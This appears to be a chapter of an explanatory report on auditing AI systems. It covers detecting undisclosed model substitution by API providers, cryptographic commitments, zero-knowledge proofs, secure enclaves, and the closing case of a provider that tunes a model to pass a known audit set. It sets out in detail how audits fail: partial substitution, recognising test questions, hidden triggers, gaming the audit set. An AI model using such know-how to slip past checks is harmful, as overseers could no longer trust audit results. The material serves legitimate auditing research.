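Casper and colleagues consider queries alone insufficient for a rigorous audit, mainly because they can miss rare failures. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so an auditor who can only send queries has to guess which inputs might cause failures. A backdoor, for example, is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, and an ordinary test set is very unlikely to include that trigger.

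An auditor with the weights can search more efficiently for inputs that make the model fail, because it can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output. It can also examine the model's internal activity. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Queries could show only that the chatbot did not pander in the conversations the auditor tried. It would be stronger evidence if nothing in the model's internal activity distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, because the model cannot adapt to a difference it does not represent. The auditor can also train the model further to test how robust its safety measures are. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which training on a small number of harmful examples removed a language model's safety training almost entirely.

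Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms at her own company, disagreed in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), on the blog mathbabe. She does not have to guess at inputs because she uses all the historical data she can get on how a system treated actual people. She thinks an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, while the engineers who will fix the problem should find the faulty component. In her view, an auditor who did both would have a conflict of interest. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she does not care how it reasons.

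The two sides have different audits in mind. O'Neil's method suits the lender from the earlier examples. Complete records of the lender's decisions show whether it refused more people in group B, and the weights add little. But the records must be complete and true, and the auditor can't check that from the weights. Casper and colleagues are largely concerned with general-purpose models, where the worst outcome may never have happened. Historical data can't show how a new model will respond to an attack that nobody has tried.

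*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* takes a middle position, treating black-box access as the minimum for any audit and adding further access when the question requires it. One reason it gives is that an auditor can attribute the answers to the system itself, whereas evidence from code or training data is less conclusive. This holds only if the auditor's interface connects to the system that people use.

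Companies worry that auditors could leak their weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work on site, as nuclear inspectors do, or use a special interface that runs their analyses without letting them copy the weights. Both arrangements protect the company, but with the second, the auditor must trust the company about which weights the interface is analysing.

### From the file to the service

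An auditor who holds the model file can compute its digest and keep a copy without relying on the provider. This shows which model the auditor studied, but not which model the provider serves to users.

The copy does make that second question easier to investigate. If the auditor has the lender's weights, input-preparation code and cut-off, it can calculate what the model would decide on any application, so every application can serve as a check query. If the lender actually used a different model that decided 5% of applications differently, an auditor who collected 59 random decisions from real customers and recalculated them would have a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch.

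This works less well for language models. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually pick each token at random according to the probabilities they calculate, so the same model can answer the same question differently. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so two copies ought to give identical answers.

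In practice, copies of the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies of the same two models, all set to always choose the most likely token. The answers never matched exactly. Small differences in how chips and software round numbers probably caused this, since one different token early on can change everything after it. A single mismatch therefore doesn't prove that a service is using a different model, and the auditor has to look for differences across many answers.

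Large models are expensive to run, which gives providers a reason to switch them. A provider could charge for a large model and serve a smaller one, an older one, or a quantised version of the same model. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 16, which saves memory and often time. Researchers call undisclosed switches like these *model substitution*. A provider could also switch models for only some requests.

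### Asking the model its name and recognising its style

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues asked each of several models 500 times, in both original and compressed form. The models usually gave only a family name and a developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. When asked directly about their size or compression, they often refused or made up a number, and fewer than 5% of the answers were correct. A provider can also tell a model to give a different name. Three models not made by Meta identified themselves correctly much less often when they were given a system prompt saying they were Meta's LLaMA.

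Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise a model's style. According to Cai and colleagues, earlier classifiers told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller models of the same series with about 80%. They then trained four kinds of classifier to separate four models from their compressed versions, using 10,000 training answers from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

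Standard benchmarks were little better at telling models apart. A compressed version of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on a test of general knowledge, against 78.2% for the original. Benchmarks can even fail to separate unrelated models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a service that advertised GPT-4o-mini but gave answers resembling those of Qwen2.5-7B, a much cheaper model. When they tested the two models directly, GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6% on a set of graduate-level science questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9%. The gap was wider on competition mathematics, where they scored 14.4% and 3.3%.

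### Comparing distributions of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the problem into a standard statistical question: do two sets of answers come from the same distribution? The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, called the reference. It then calculates the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which compares how similar the answers are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets:

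discrepancy = similarity within the reference's answers + similarity within the service's answers − 2 × similarity between the two

Gao and colleagues measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where their tokens match. Suppose the prompt asks for a colour and the answer is one token. The reference outputs red half the time and blue half the time, while the service returns red 90% of the time and blue otherwise. Two answers from the reference match with probability 0.50, two from the service with probability 0.82, and one from each with probability 0.50. The discrepancy is 0.50 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.32. If the service were running the same model, the discrepancy would be zero, apart from sampling error.

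To judge whether a measured discrepancy is larger than chance would produce, the auditor can pool the two sets of answers, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the discrepancy, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a discrepancy as large as the measured one, the auditor concludes that the distributions differ.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a difference that exists) of 77.4%. The simulated changes included compression and watermarking, which slightly alters a model's word choices so that its text can be recognised later.

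In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services through which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test flagged 11 services, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. Perplexity's version of the smallest model differed from Meta's about as much as a different model would have. Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. Liang, a co-author, had co-founded Together and disclosed this in the paper. The flagged services did not behave like the published weights, but compression, watermarking or badly configured software could have caused that.

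The test is much weaker when the provider switches only part of the traffic. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from its compressed 8-bit version. When 20% came from the compressed version, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. For smaller models, the test detected the switch less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the compressed version.

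The formula helps explain the first result. The discrepancy is a squared distance, so switching 20% of the traffic reduces it to 0.2², or 4%, of its full value. In the colour example, the service would return red 58% of the time, and the discrepancy would fall from 0.32 to about 0.013. An auditor would need many more answers to distinguish that from chance.

### Ranks and log-probabilities

Asking the same question ten times may also look suspicious to the provider. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that sends each prompt only once, using prompts from real conversations:

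1. The auditor sends a prompt to the service and gets one answer.
2. It generates 100 answers to the same prompt with its own copy of the model.
3. It scores all 101 answers by how unexpected their tokens are to that copy.
4. It records where the service's answer ranks among the other 100.

If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so one answer near the top proves little. But over 100 prompts, about ten answers should fall in each tenth, so 30 in the top tenth would be strong evidence of a different model.

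Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests using 100 answers from the service and averaged each test's power over every possible share of switched traffic. The rank test reached 39% and the discrepancy test 21% for a 4-bit version of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 59% and 50% for Mistral 7B. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions. The rank test reached 86% to 90% when the provider had secretly added a system prompt telling the model to ignore its safety training.

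The rank test was also less sensitive to trivial differences in format. On one commercial service, the discrepancy test flagged Mistral every time, while the rank test usually did not. This happened because the service left out a space at the beginning of its answers, which shifted every character by one position and ruined the comparison. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the discrepancy test flagged the service only 21% of the time.

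An auditor can learn more from each answer if the service also returns *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. The auditor runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares the numbers token by token. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest of the software methods, because even compression changes the numbers noticeably. But different chips and software also change them slightly, so the auditor has to allow some tolerance. The test also works only if the provider supplies log-probabilities, and a provider that wanted to avoid it could stop returning them. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log-probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each step, while Anthropic returned none.

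### Honest providers differ too

A service can run the right weights and still produce unusual answers, because providers choose their own temperatures, add system prompts, and penalize repetition. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that system prompts alone made text-based tests wrongly flag honest providers. It proposes comparing which tools a model uses when it works as an agent, instead of its text.

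Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate honest variation from partial substitution. An honest setting tends to shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. Their test first finds the temperature at which the whole batch of answers looks most normal to the auditor's copy of the model. It then gives each answer a score:

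score = (surprise of the answer − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens count for more. The test counts the answers that score above 3. If the scores followed a bell curve exactly, an honest service would produce fewer than one such answer in 200. In practice, Mei and colleagues had to allow between five and eight, depending on the model and the length of the answers. They set these limits by running the real model under 16 to 19 configurations and taking the most permissive result.

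None of the 26 ordinary honest services tested had a false-alarm rate above 7%. When the main substitutes answered 10% of 200 requests, adapted versions of the discrepancy and rank tests with the same tolerance for honest settings never detected them. The table shows how often the new test detected this amount of substitution in services that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B.

| Model that answered 10% of requests | Short answers (up to 30 tokens) | Ordinary answers (up to 400 tokens) |
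|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model of the same generation | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model that is cheaper to run | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside company | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from its developer | 42% | 0% |

The previous release was the hardest substitute to detect, and how hard depended heavily on who was running it. Rare substitution is hard to detect whichever other model is used. If a provider switched 2% of requests, only about four of the 200 answers would come from the other model, which is below all of the limits.

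The choice of configurations also determines which services count as honest. When Mei and colleagues left out the repetition penalties, the test flagged the developer's own service in 27% of audits with short answers. With the penalties included, it still flagged a service that openly added its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with ordinary ones. The honest configurations included compressed weights, so the test allows some of the changes that Cai and colleagues count as substitution. An auditor therefore has to decide beforehand what "the same model" means. If it tested the safety of the uncompressed weights, it may not want to accept a compressed version.

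### Where the trusted copy comes from

The discrepancy test, the rank test, the comparison of log-probabilities and the test by Mei and colleagues all need a trusted reference, and all but the discrepancy test need the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights for Llama, Qwen or Gemma. For closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, the auditor has the weights only if the developer provides them.

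If the suspect is a reseller, the auditor can use the developer's official service as the reference instead. Zhang and colleagues found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 services from three of the resellers by comparing answers to fixed questions with the known response patterns of many models. Eleven of the 24 appeared to be running a different model from the one advertised.

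Zhang and colleagues checked how reliable that figure is by setting up their own services, half of which secretly ran another model. Their main method missed 5% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest services. The discrepancy test missed 19% of the substitutions. So most of the 11 failures probably reflect real differences, although they stress that a match with another model's behavior supports a finding of substitution but does not prove it.

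A service can also pass this kind of identity check and still perform much worse than the original. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched that model in the check, but they answered only about 37% of the questions on a medical exam correctly, compared with 84% for the official service. The cause of the gap is unknown.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares resellers with the official service by asking about moderately obscure facts. It uses questions that a model answers the same way every time but other models often answer differently. Common facts are less useful because most models know them, and a model's answers about very obscure facts vary between attempts. The answers don't have to be correct, and a wrong date that one model always repeats can identify it better than the right date.

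The auditor asks the official service a few hundred such questions twice to measure how often its answers change. For Claude Opus 4.6, they changed 4.3% of the time. The auditor then asks the reseller the same questions and checks whether its answers differ from the official ones more often than this variation would explain.

In tests on 16 models, the method detected all 155 substitutions that could have benefited a reseller and raised no false alarms in 16 honest cases. It also raised none in 30 honest cases with unfamiliar system prompts and temperatures, where the discrepancy test raised 29. An audit of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model tested, cost about $0.67 once the auditor had prepared the questions. Partial substitution was again harder to detect. The reseller had to substitute the model on 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the two models, for the method to have a 95% chance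 of detecting it.

Fang and colleagues then tested 28 services on six reseller platforms and flagged seven, although two were close to the threshold. Six of the seven were selling Claude models. On one platform, answers from the supposed Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the official ones 48% of the time. Fang and colleagues point out that a flag shows that a service is inconsistent with the official one, but not why.

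None of this helps when the developer is itself the provider under audit, because its official service is then the one being checked. The auditor could compare the audit interface with an ordinary customer account, or compare the service today with the same service last month, as Gao and colleagues suggest for tracking changes. Either comparison could reveal a difference, but the two would match if the developer had put the same wrong model behind both.

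The weights are most helpful for checking which model is in use, because they give the auditor a reference that the developer cannot change afterwards. To compare the service with that reference, the auditor also needs an ordinary account, enough computing power to run the model, and the system prompts and settings that the developer uses for real customers. Without those settings, the auditor may wrongly conclude that the developer has substituted another model.

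### What a match leaves open

Checking whether the deployed model is the audited one is itself a black-box test, because the auditor can only query the deployed model. If the two behave differently only when a rare trigger appears, ordinary questions will not reveal the difference, even if the auditor has studied every weight of the audited copy.

As with check queries, the result also depends on the provider not recognising the test. Fixed questions are easy to recognise once public, while natural prompts and newly written questions are harder. But Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their method against a provider that knew exactly how it worked, and Fang and colleagues do not claim security against a provider that can recognise every question. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method available in 2025 could reliably catch a determined provider, and see more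 promise in attested hardware.

Zhang and colleagues note that passing their checks in one period does not show that a service will keep running the same model. Four of the 17 resellers had closed before they finished writing. An auditor can repeat the cheaper tests every week, but a provider will still pass if it switches models between tests, or only for customers who do not resemble the auditor.

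## What do commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware add?

The tests in the previous section look for signs that a service has switched models, and a careful provider can avoid leaving any. With cryptography or secure hardware, the provider instead has to show which model produced an answer, and the auditor or customer rejects any answer without valid evidence.

### A certified audit, step by step

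*Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal, Adi and colleagues, 2020) sets out an early design in which a regulator tests a model without seeing its weights and then signs a hash of it. Customers accept a decision only if it comes from a model with the signed hash. Both steps use secure computation, a set of methods that let several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their inputs.

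In later designs, the provider does most of the work alone, using zero-knowledge proofs. For the lender in the running example, such an audit has three steps:

1. The lender publishes a commitment to one file that contains its weights, its input-preparation code and its cut-off.
2. The auditor picks 400 applicants, and the lender proves that the committed model's decisions on them show a gap of at most 0.05.
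3. Whenever a real customer applies, the lender sends its decision together with a proof that the committed model reached that decision on that application.

The second step rules out altered answers, because the lender can't prove that they came from the committed model.

But the lender could commit to a second, fairer model, prove that it passes, and keep using the old one for its customers. Every proof in the audit would be valid. Only the third step prevents this switch, because a customer whose decision came from the old model would receive no valid proof.

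All customers must also check their proofs against the same published string. If the lender could send each customer a different string, it could use a different model for each and still give a valid proof for every decision. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) calls this requirement model uniformity.

None of this reduces sampling error. Segal and colleagues calculate how many people an auditor needs to be confident that the true gap is within the limit:

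people per group ≥ 2/(permitted gap − measured gap)² × ln(2 × number of groups × number of outcomes/risk of error)

With two groups, two outcomes, a permitted gap of 0.05 and a 5% risk of error, the auditor needs about 4,060 people per group even if the measured gap is zero. If the measured gap is 0.04, the number rises to about 100,000. The formula is conservative, and the auditor needed far fewer people with the ordinary confidence interval.

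### What a zero-knowledge proof guarantees

A zero-knowledge proof involves a prover, a verifier and a program that both know. The prover has a secret input and wants to show that the program accepts it. In the lender's audit, the secret input is the model file and the random number used in the commitment. The program hashes the two together, runs the model on the 400 applicants, and accepts if the hash matches the published one and the gap is at most 0.05.

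Yadav and colleagues list three properties. *Completeness* means that a lender whose claim is true can convince an honest auditor. *Soundness* means that a lender whose claim is false has only a negligible chance of convincing one, no matter how it departs from the rules. *Zero knowledge* means that even a dishonest auditor learns nothing about the model except that the claim is true. The auditor therefore learns less than in a black-box audit, where it sees the model's answer to every query.

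To build a proof, the provider has to turn the model's arithmetic into a list of conditions. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) does this by putting the numbers from the calculation in a large grid and attaching rules to them. Suppose the model divides 18 by 5 and rounds down. The grid contains a quotient of 3 and a remainder of 3, and the rules require that 18 = 5 × 3 + 3 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 4. A false quotient of 4 would need a remainder of −2, which breaks the second rule. The proof system encodes the rules as polynomials, and the provider commits to these polynomials and proves that they take the right values. The verifier can then check the whole grid without seeing the secret numbers in it.

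The grid holds only whole numbers, so the provider has to scale and round the model's fractions. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues found that three image classifiers were about 10 to 11 percentage points less accurate when every division was rounded down instead of to the nearest whole number. The proof applies to the rounded model, so the provider has to serve that version to customers too.

### What ZkAudit, FairProof and OATH prove

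In ZkAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the provider commits to every training example, trains the model and commits to the final weights. It then proves that training on the committed data produced those weights. After that, a user can request an audit, which may be any calculation on the data or weights, and the provider publishes the result with a proof. For example, a copyright holder could ask whether any training image closely resembles one of their own. A user of a recommendation service could ask whether the service ranks an item lower than its own scores imply.

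The tests covered image classifiers and a small film recommender. Proving a single training step on one image took between 26 and 328 seconds, while checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. At cloud prices, the cheapest audit cost $0.42 and estimated a film's rank to within five percentage points. The most expensive cost $8,456 and measured how the recommendations would change if the model had been trained differently. Checking 1,020 training images for copies cost $108.

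ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture, and it can't detect tampering with the training data that happened before the provider committed to the data. Its audits apply to the committed weights, so the provider would need a separate proof to show that a customer's answer came from those weights.

FairProof does this for every answer and adds a personal certificate of fairness, which is a distance. Anyone whose other details are within that distance of the applicant's would have received the same decision, regardless of gender or other protected characteristics. A larger distance means fairer treatment.

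The networks that FairProof covers divide all possible applications into regions, and within each region the model's score is a linear function of the inputs. The algorithm starts in the applicant's region and works outward until it reaches a boundary where the decision changes. It repeats this search for each value of the protected characteristic and reports the shortest distance it finds. To save computation, it measures the distance to the plane containing each boundary instead of to the boundary itself, so the reported distance may be too short but never too long.

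The provider has to prove every region the search visits, so the amount of work grows quickly with the size of the network. Yadav and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of between two and eight units. On a German credit dataset, one certificate took 1.17 minutes on average and occupied 43.5 KB. Franzese and colleagues put the wait for a network with 130 parameters at almost four minutes per customer.

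Individual fairness also differs from demographic parity. A lender that decides on income alone treats people with equal incomes equally, and can give all its applicants good certificates. But if group A earns more than group B, the lender may still approve 60% of group A and 45% of group B.

OATH, the system by Franzese and colleagues in which customers send the auditor commitments to their data, measures that gap among actual applicants. First, the provider commits to a model, with a separate cut-off for each group, and proves that the gap is within the limit on a dataset it chooses. The proof took about 157 seconds for 45,222 records. A later step reveals whether the provider's dataset is unrepresentative.

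Next, the provider answers customers without any zero-knowledge proof. The customer signs the application, the provider signs the decision, and the customer sends the auditor a hash of both. This takes about a quarter of a second. If the records later disagree, the signatures show who changed them.

Finally, the provider commits to all the applications and decisions and proves that the gap across them is within the limit. The auditor draws a random sample from each group. For every sampled record, the provider proves that the committed model made the decision and that the record matches the customer's hash. The chance of catching a provider that has misstated the gap is at least

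1 − (1 − *e*/2)^*v*

where *e* is the size of the misstatement and *v* is the number of records checked in each group. The gap can be wrong by *e* only if at least one group's approval rate is wrong by *e*/2 or more, so at least that share of the group's records must be false.

The lender needs to understate its gap by 0.10. Checking 90 records per group would catch this 99% of the time, however many customers the lender has. Catching a misstatement of 0.01 at the same rate would take 919 records per group. The formula resembles the one for check queries, but here the auditor can check any record, and the provider learns which ones only after it has committed to all of them.

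With 7,600 checked records in total, the chance of missing a misstatement of 0.01 is about five in a billion. This audit took about 5,000 seconds on a laptop for logistic regression, a simple scoring formula. Matching records to the customers' hashes took longer than proving the decisions, but for larger models, proving the decisions would take most of the time. Franzese and colleagues cite about nine minutes for one proof with ResNet-101, a large image classifier. At that rate, 7,600 proofs would take 47 days.

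OATH gives individual customers much weaker protection than FairProof does. If a lender with a million customers used the wrong model for one of them, an audit sample of 7,600 would include that person less than 1% of the time. The audit also comes after the lender's decision, so the customer would already have received the wrong one.

| | ZkAudit | FairProof | OATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | Training data and weights | Weights | Model, cut-offs, and customers' applications and decisions |
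| Proved | Training, then any agreed calculation on data or weights | Each decision and its fairness certificate | Gap among real customers, with random checks of decisions |
| Models tested | Image classifiers, small recommender | Networks with two tiny hidden layers | Logistic regression and small networks; larger ones by estimate |
| Cost | $0.42 to $8,456 per audit | About 1.2 minutes per decision on German credit data | 0.25 seconds per customer, plus about 83 minutes per audit for logistic regression |

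### Proofs for language models

Language models have far more parameters than these, and a long answer takes many steps of calculation. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose system that took 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from Llama 2 7B. It also cites zkLLM, which took 986 seconds to commit to Llama 2 13B and another 803 seconds to prove one forward pass (one run through the whole network). At one such proof per token, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

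That estimate may be too high. A language model can calculate its probabilities at every position in a finished text in one pass, so a single proof could cover a whole answer once the provider has generated it.

Proving has since become faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 388 seconds to produce a proof for the 7-billion-parameter model. The proof is 183 KB and takes 2.4 seconds to check. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which is mainly about proving how a model was trained, includes proofs of a pass over 512 tokens.

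| System | Model | One proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose system, reported in 2025 | Llama 2 7B | One token | 2,646 seconds |
| zkLLM, reported in 2025 | Llama 2 13B | One forward pass | 803 seconds |
| zkLLM, reported in 2026 | Llama 2 7B | One inference | 388 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT, October 2026 | Four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters | 512 tokens | 41–59 seconds |
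| zkLLMPoT, October 2026 | Largest model tested, 13 billion parameters | 512 tokens | 131 seconds |

The times aren't strictly comparable, because the text lengths and probably the hardware differ, and the zkLLMPoT figures include only the operations that its proofs cover. For 13 billion parameters, the newest time is about a sixth of the older one. Proving time also grew more slowly than model size, with 104 times as many parameters taking 8.3 times as long. Softmax, the function that turns scores into proportions, took 56–64% of the proving time in the models with one to two billion parameters.

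Dividing the work can also save time. In *NanoZK* (2026), the provider makes a separate proof for each layer of the model. Different machines can prove the layers at the same time, so the wait depends on the slowest layer. The verifier checks that each layer starts from the numbers the previous one produced, and that the commitment to the weights matches the one the provider announced.

A provider can produce proofs much faster by giving up some secrecy. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to all of the model's internal activity in 5.8 milliseconds. The provider then opens the values along a path through the network, and the verifier checks them in about 12 milliseconds. But each proof reveals some of the weights and internal activity, which a zero-knowledge proof would hide.

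Providers could also prove only a random sample of answers, as in OATH. If one answer in 100 came from another model, a random sample of 459 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of these answers. For a model with one to two billion parameters and answers of up to 512 tokens, each proof takes 59 seconds, so 459 proofs would take about seven and a half hours. The black-box tests in the previous section could hardly detect such rare substitution. However, the provider would have to commit to all its answers before learning which ones it must prove.

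The provider would also have to commit to the random numbers it uses to pick tokens. Otherwise it could generate many answers with the committed model, send the one it liked best, and prove that the model had produced it. In OATH, the customer and the provider draw these numbers jointly.

### Secure hardware

An enclave is a protected part of a computer, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change what is inside. Cloud companies sell enclaves under the name confidential computing. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes them as the computationally efficient alternative to zero-knowledge proofs, because the model runs normally and the chip certifies the run.

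The chip does this through attestation. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the process:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control.
3. The user sends a fresh random number. The chip signs a statement containing this number, all the hashes and a new encryption key for the session.
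4. The user checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. Only then does the user send any data, encrypted with the new key.

The random number stops the provider from replaying an old statement. The session key ensures that the user is connected to the enclave itself, not to another machine that has a copy of the statement.

A matching hash helps only if someone has examined the software behind it. An enclave could start with the right program and still let an administrator log in and change it. Trask and colleagues therefore disable remote logins and use software whose hash anyone can reproduce by building it from public code. The chip's lowest-level software remains closed, so users have to trust the manufacturer for that part.

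To attest a model, the enclave has to hash the weights as well as the software. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses these hashes in a complete certified audit. The provider and the auditor each send encrypted files to an enclave, which runs the test. The enclave signs a statement that links the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the test questions, and publishes the statement in a public log. An enclave that serves customers loads the model and stops if the model's hash differs from the audited one. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, the question, the answer and the audit score.

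The paper's prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's enclaves, which had no GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a GPU without an enclave. The missing GPU was the larger factor, because running the same model on ordinary processors without an enclave cost $2.61, or 21.7 times the GPU cost (the paper's headline figure), and the enclave slightly more than doubled that. Limited memory also forced the team to compress the model to 4 bits. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the GPU.

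The enclave can attest that it made the compressed model from the original. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a provider could then deploy the original and treat the compressed model's audit as a good approximation. An auditor may disagree, because the two models' results differ by more than seven percentage points.

Newer GPUs have their own enclaves, which avoid most of the slowdown. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on an NVIDIA H100 with and without the enclave. Using the enclave reduced tokens per second by 15% for a single request, but by only 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to how a commercial service runs.

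*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attests more than a model's weights. It can show, for example, that a provider fine-tuned a model on a particular dataset, or that a whole conversation came from one model. Attestation added less than 11% overhead to common operations, probably on top of the ordinary overhead of an enclave.

Attestation can also cover other parts of the deployed model. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft Azure's confidential inference service has a publicly verifiable policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. A provider that secretly changed the system prompt would fail the attestation check even if it kept the same weights.

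### Trials with AI developers

Enclaves can also hide the auditor's questions from the provider. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 test of this by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for sharing data securely, with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). In place of their real secrets, the parties used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the model took only 71 seconds of that, so people spent most of the time agreeing what to run.

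According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the trial did not reach the main goal of protecting two organisations' actual secrets. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that did reach it. One used unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, and another used questions from Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the questions.

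Both sides had to approve the code before it ran. If one side hid part of its code, the system let that part call only listed functions that could not send data out of the enclave.

These trials hide the questions from the provider, so it can't prepare for them or choose its answers by hand. They don't address model substitution, because the enclave shuts down after the test and never serves a customer. To link the result to the public Gemini service, Google would also have to run that service in enclaves and let users check that its weights have the same hash as the tested weights.

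### Trust in the chip maker

A zero-knowledge proof depends on mathematics and correct software, while an enclave also depends on the chip's manufacturer. Trask and colleagues say in the 2026 paper that a cloud company would have to collude with the manufacturer to defeat the protection. Anyone who obtained a chip's secret keys could also forge its statements.

Collusion is a bigger worry when one company has several roles. For example, Amazon supplies both the cloud and the enclave hardware that Schnabl and colleagues used. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' chips, so that each user can rely on the maker they trust. But this increases the risk of a leak, because breaking any one of the enclaves would expose the model and the questions.

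A provider that runs its own servers has physical access to the chips. Chantasantitam and colleagues trust Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware and exclude physical attacks from their analysis, so their guarantees don't cover a provider that physically tampers with its own machines.

| Added to a black-box audit | Guarantee about the audited answers | Guarantee about users' answers | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
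| Published commitment | None by itself, but nobody can later pass off another file as the committed one | None | A secure hash function |
| Zero-knowledge proof on the audit set | They came from the committed model | None | A sound proof system |
| Zero-knowledge proof with every answer | None unless the provider also proves the audit set | Each came from the committed model | A sound proof system, and users who check against the same commitment |
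| Customers' commitments and random proofs | The reported gap covers real customers | Nearly all came from the committed model | Wide participation and no collusion |
| Enclave for the audit only | They came from a model with a known hash, and the provider did not see the questions | None | The chip maker and the software in the enclave |
| Enclaves for the audit and the service | They came from a model with a known hash | Each came from a model with the same hash | The chip maker, the software, and users who check the statements |

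## What can still go wrong after the provider has committed?

Once the lender has published a commitment to a model and proves that every answer comes from that model, it can't alter its answers to the auditor or use a different model for customers. But the lender still chooses which model to commit to, and it may already know the test when it chooses.

Suppose the auditor sends the lender the 400 applications a week before the lender publishes its commitment. The lender trains a model that treats these 400 people evenly and refuses most other applicants from group B. It commits to that model, proves that the gap on the audit set is at most 0.05, and attaches a valid proof to every later decision. All of these proofs are true, because the same committed model passed the audit and made the later decisions.

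Luck and colleagues describe this as a gap in the cryptographic guarantee. A proof covers one fixed model and one fixed audit set, but the public wants to know whether the model would also pass on new cases from the same population.

A proof of correct training, such as the one ZkAudit provides, would not solve this problem, because the lender can follow the declared procedure on training data that it prepared with the audit in mind.

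### How far audit results and real results can diverge

Luck and colleagues tested this mainly on decision trees, which decide through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant's income exceeds a certain amount. A tree with enough questions can single out individual people, so it can memorise an audit set.

The experiments used six public datasets about employment, income, reoffending, crime and credit. In each, 30% of the records stood in for future cases and another 1,000 formed the audit set (500 for the smallest dataset). The simulated provider could train on the rest and knew some or all of the audit set.

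In one attack, the model was over 99% accurate in the audit and under 30% accurate on fresh data. Random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no cases right, so the provider had made the model wrong on purpose. The result shows that a provider can control the two scores almost independently, though a real company would hardly want a model this inaccurate. In a fairness version of the attack, run on three of the datasets, the demographic parity gap between men and women was close to 0 in the audit and close to 1 outside it.

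Another test imitated a more plausible fraud, in which an insurer saves money by denying claims. It used the employment data, with one of the two outcomes standing for a denial. In the audit, the model denied about as many claims as an honest model would, but on fresh cases it denied almost all of them. It was still right on about 60% of the fresh cases, because denial was the correct answer for about that many.

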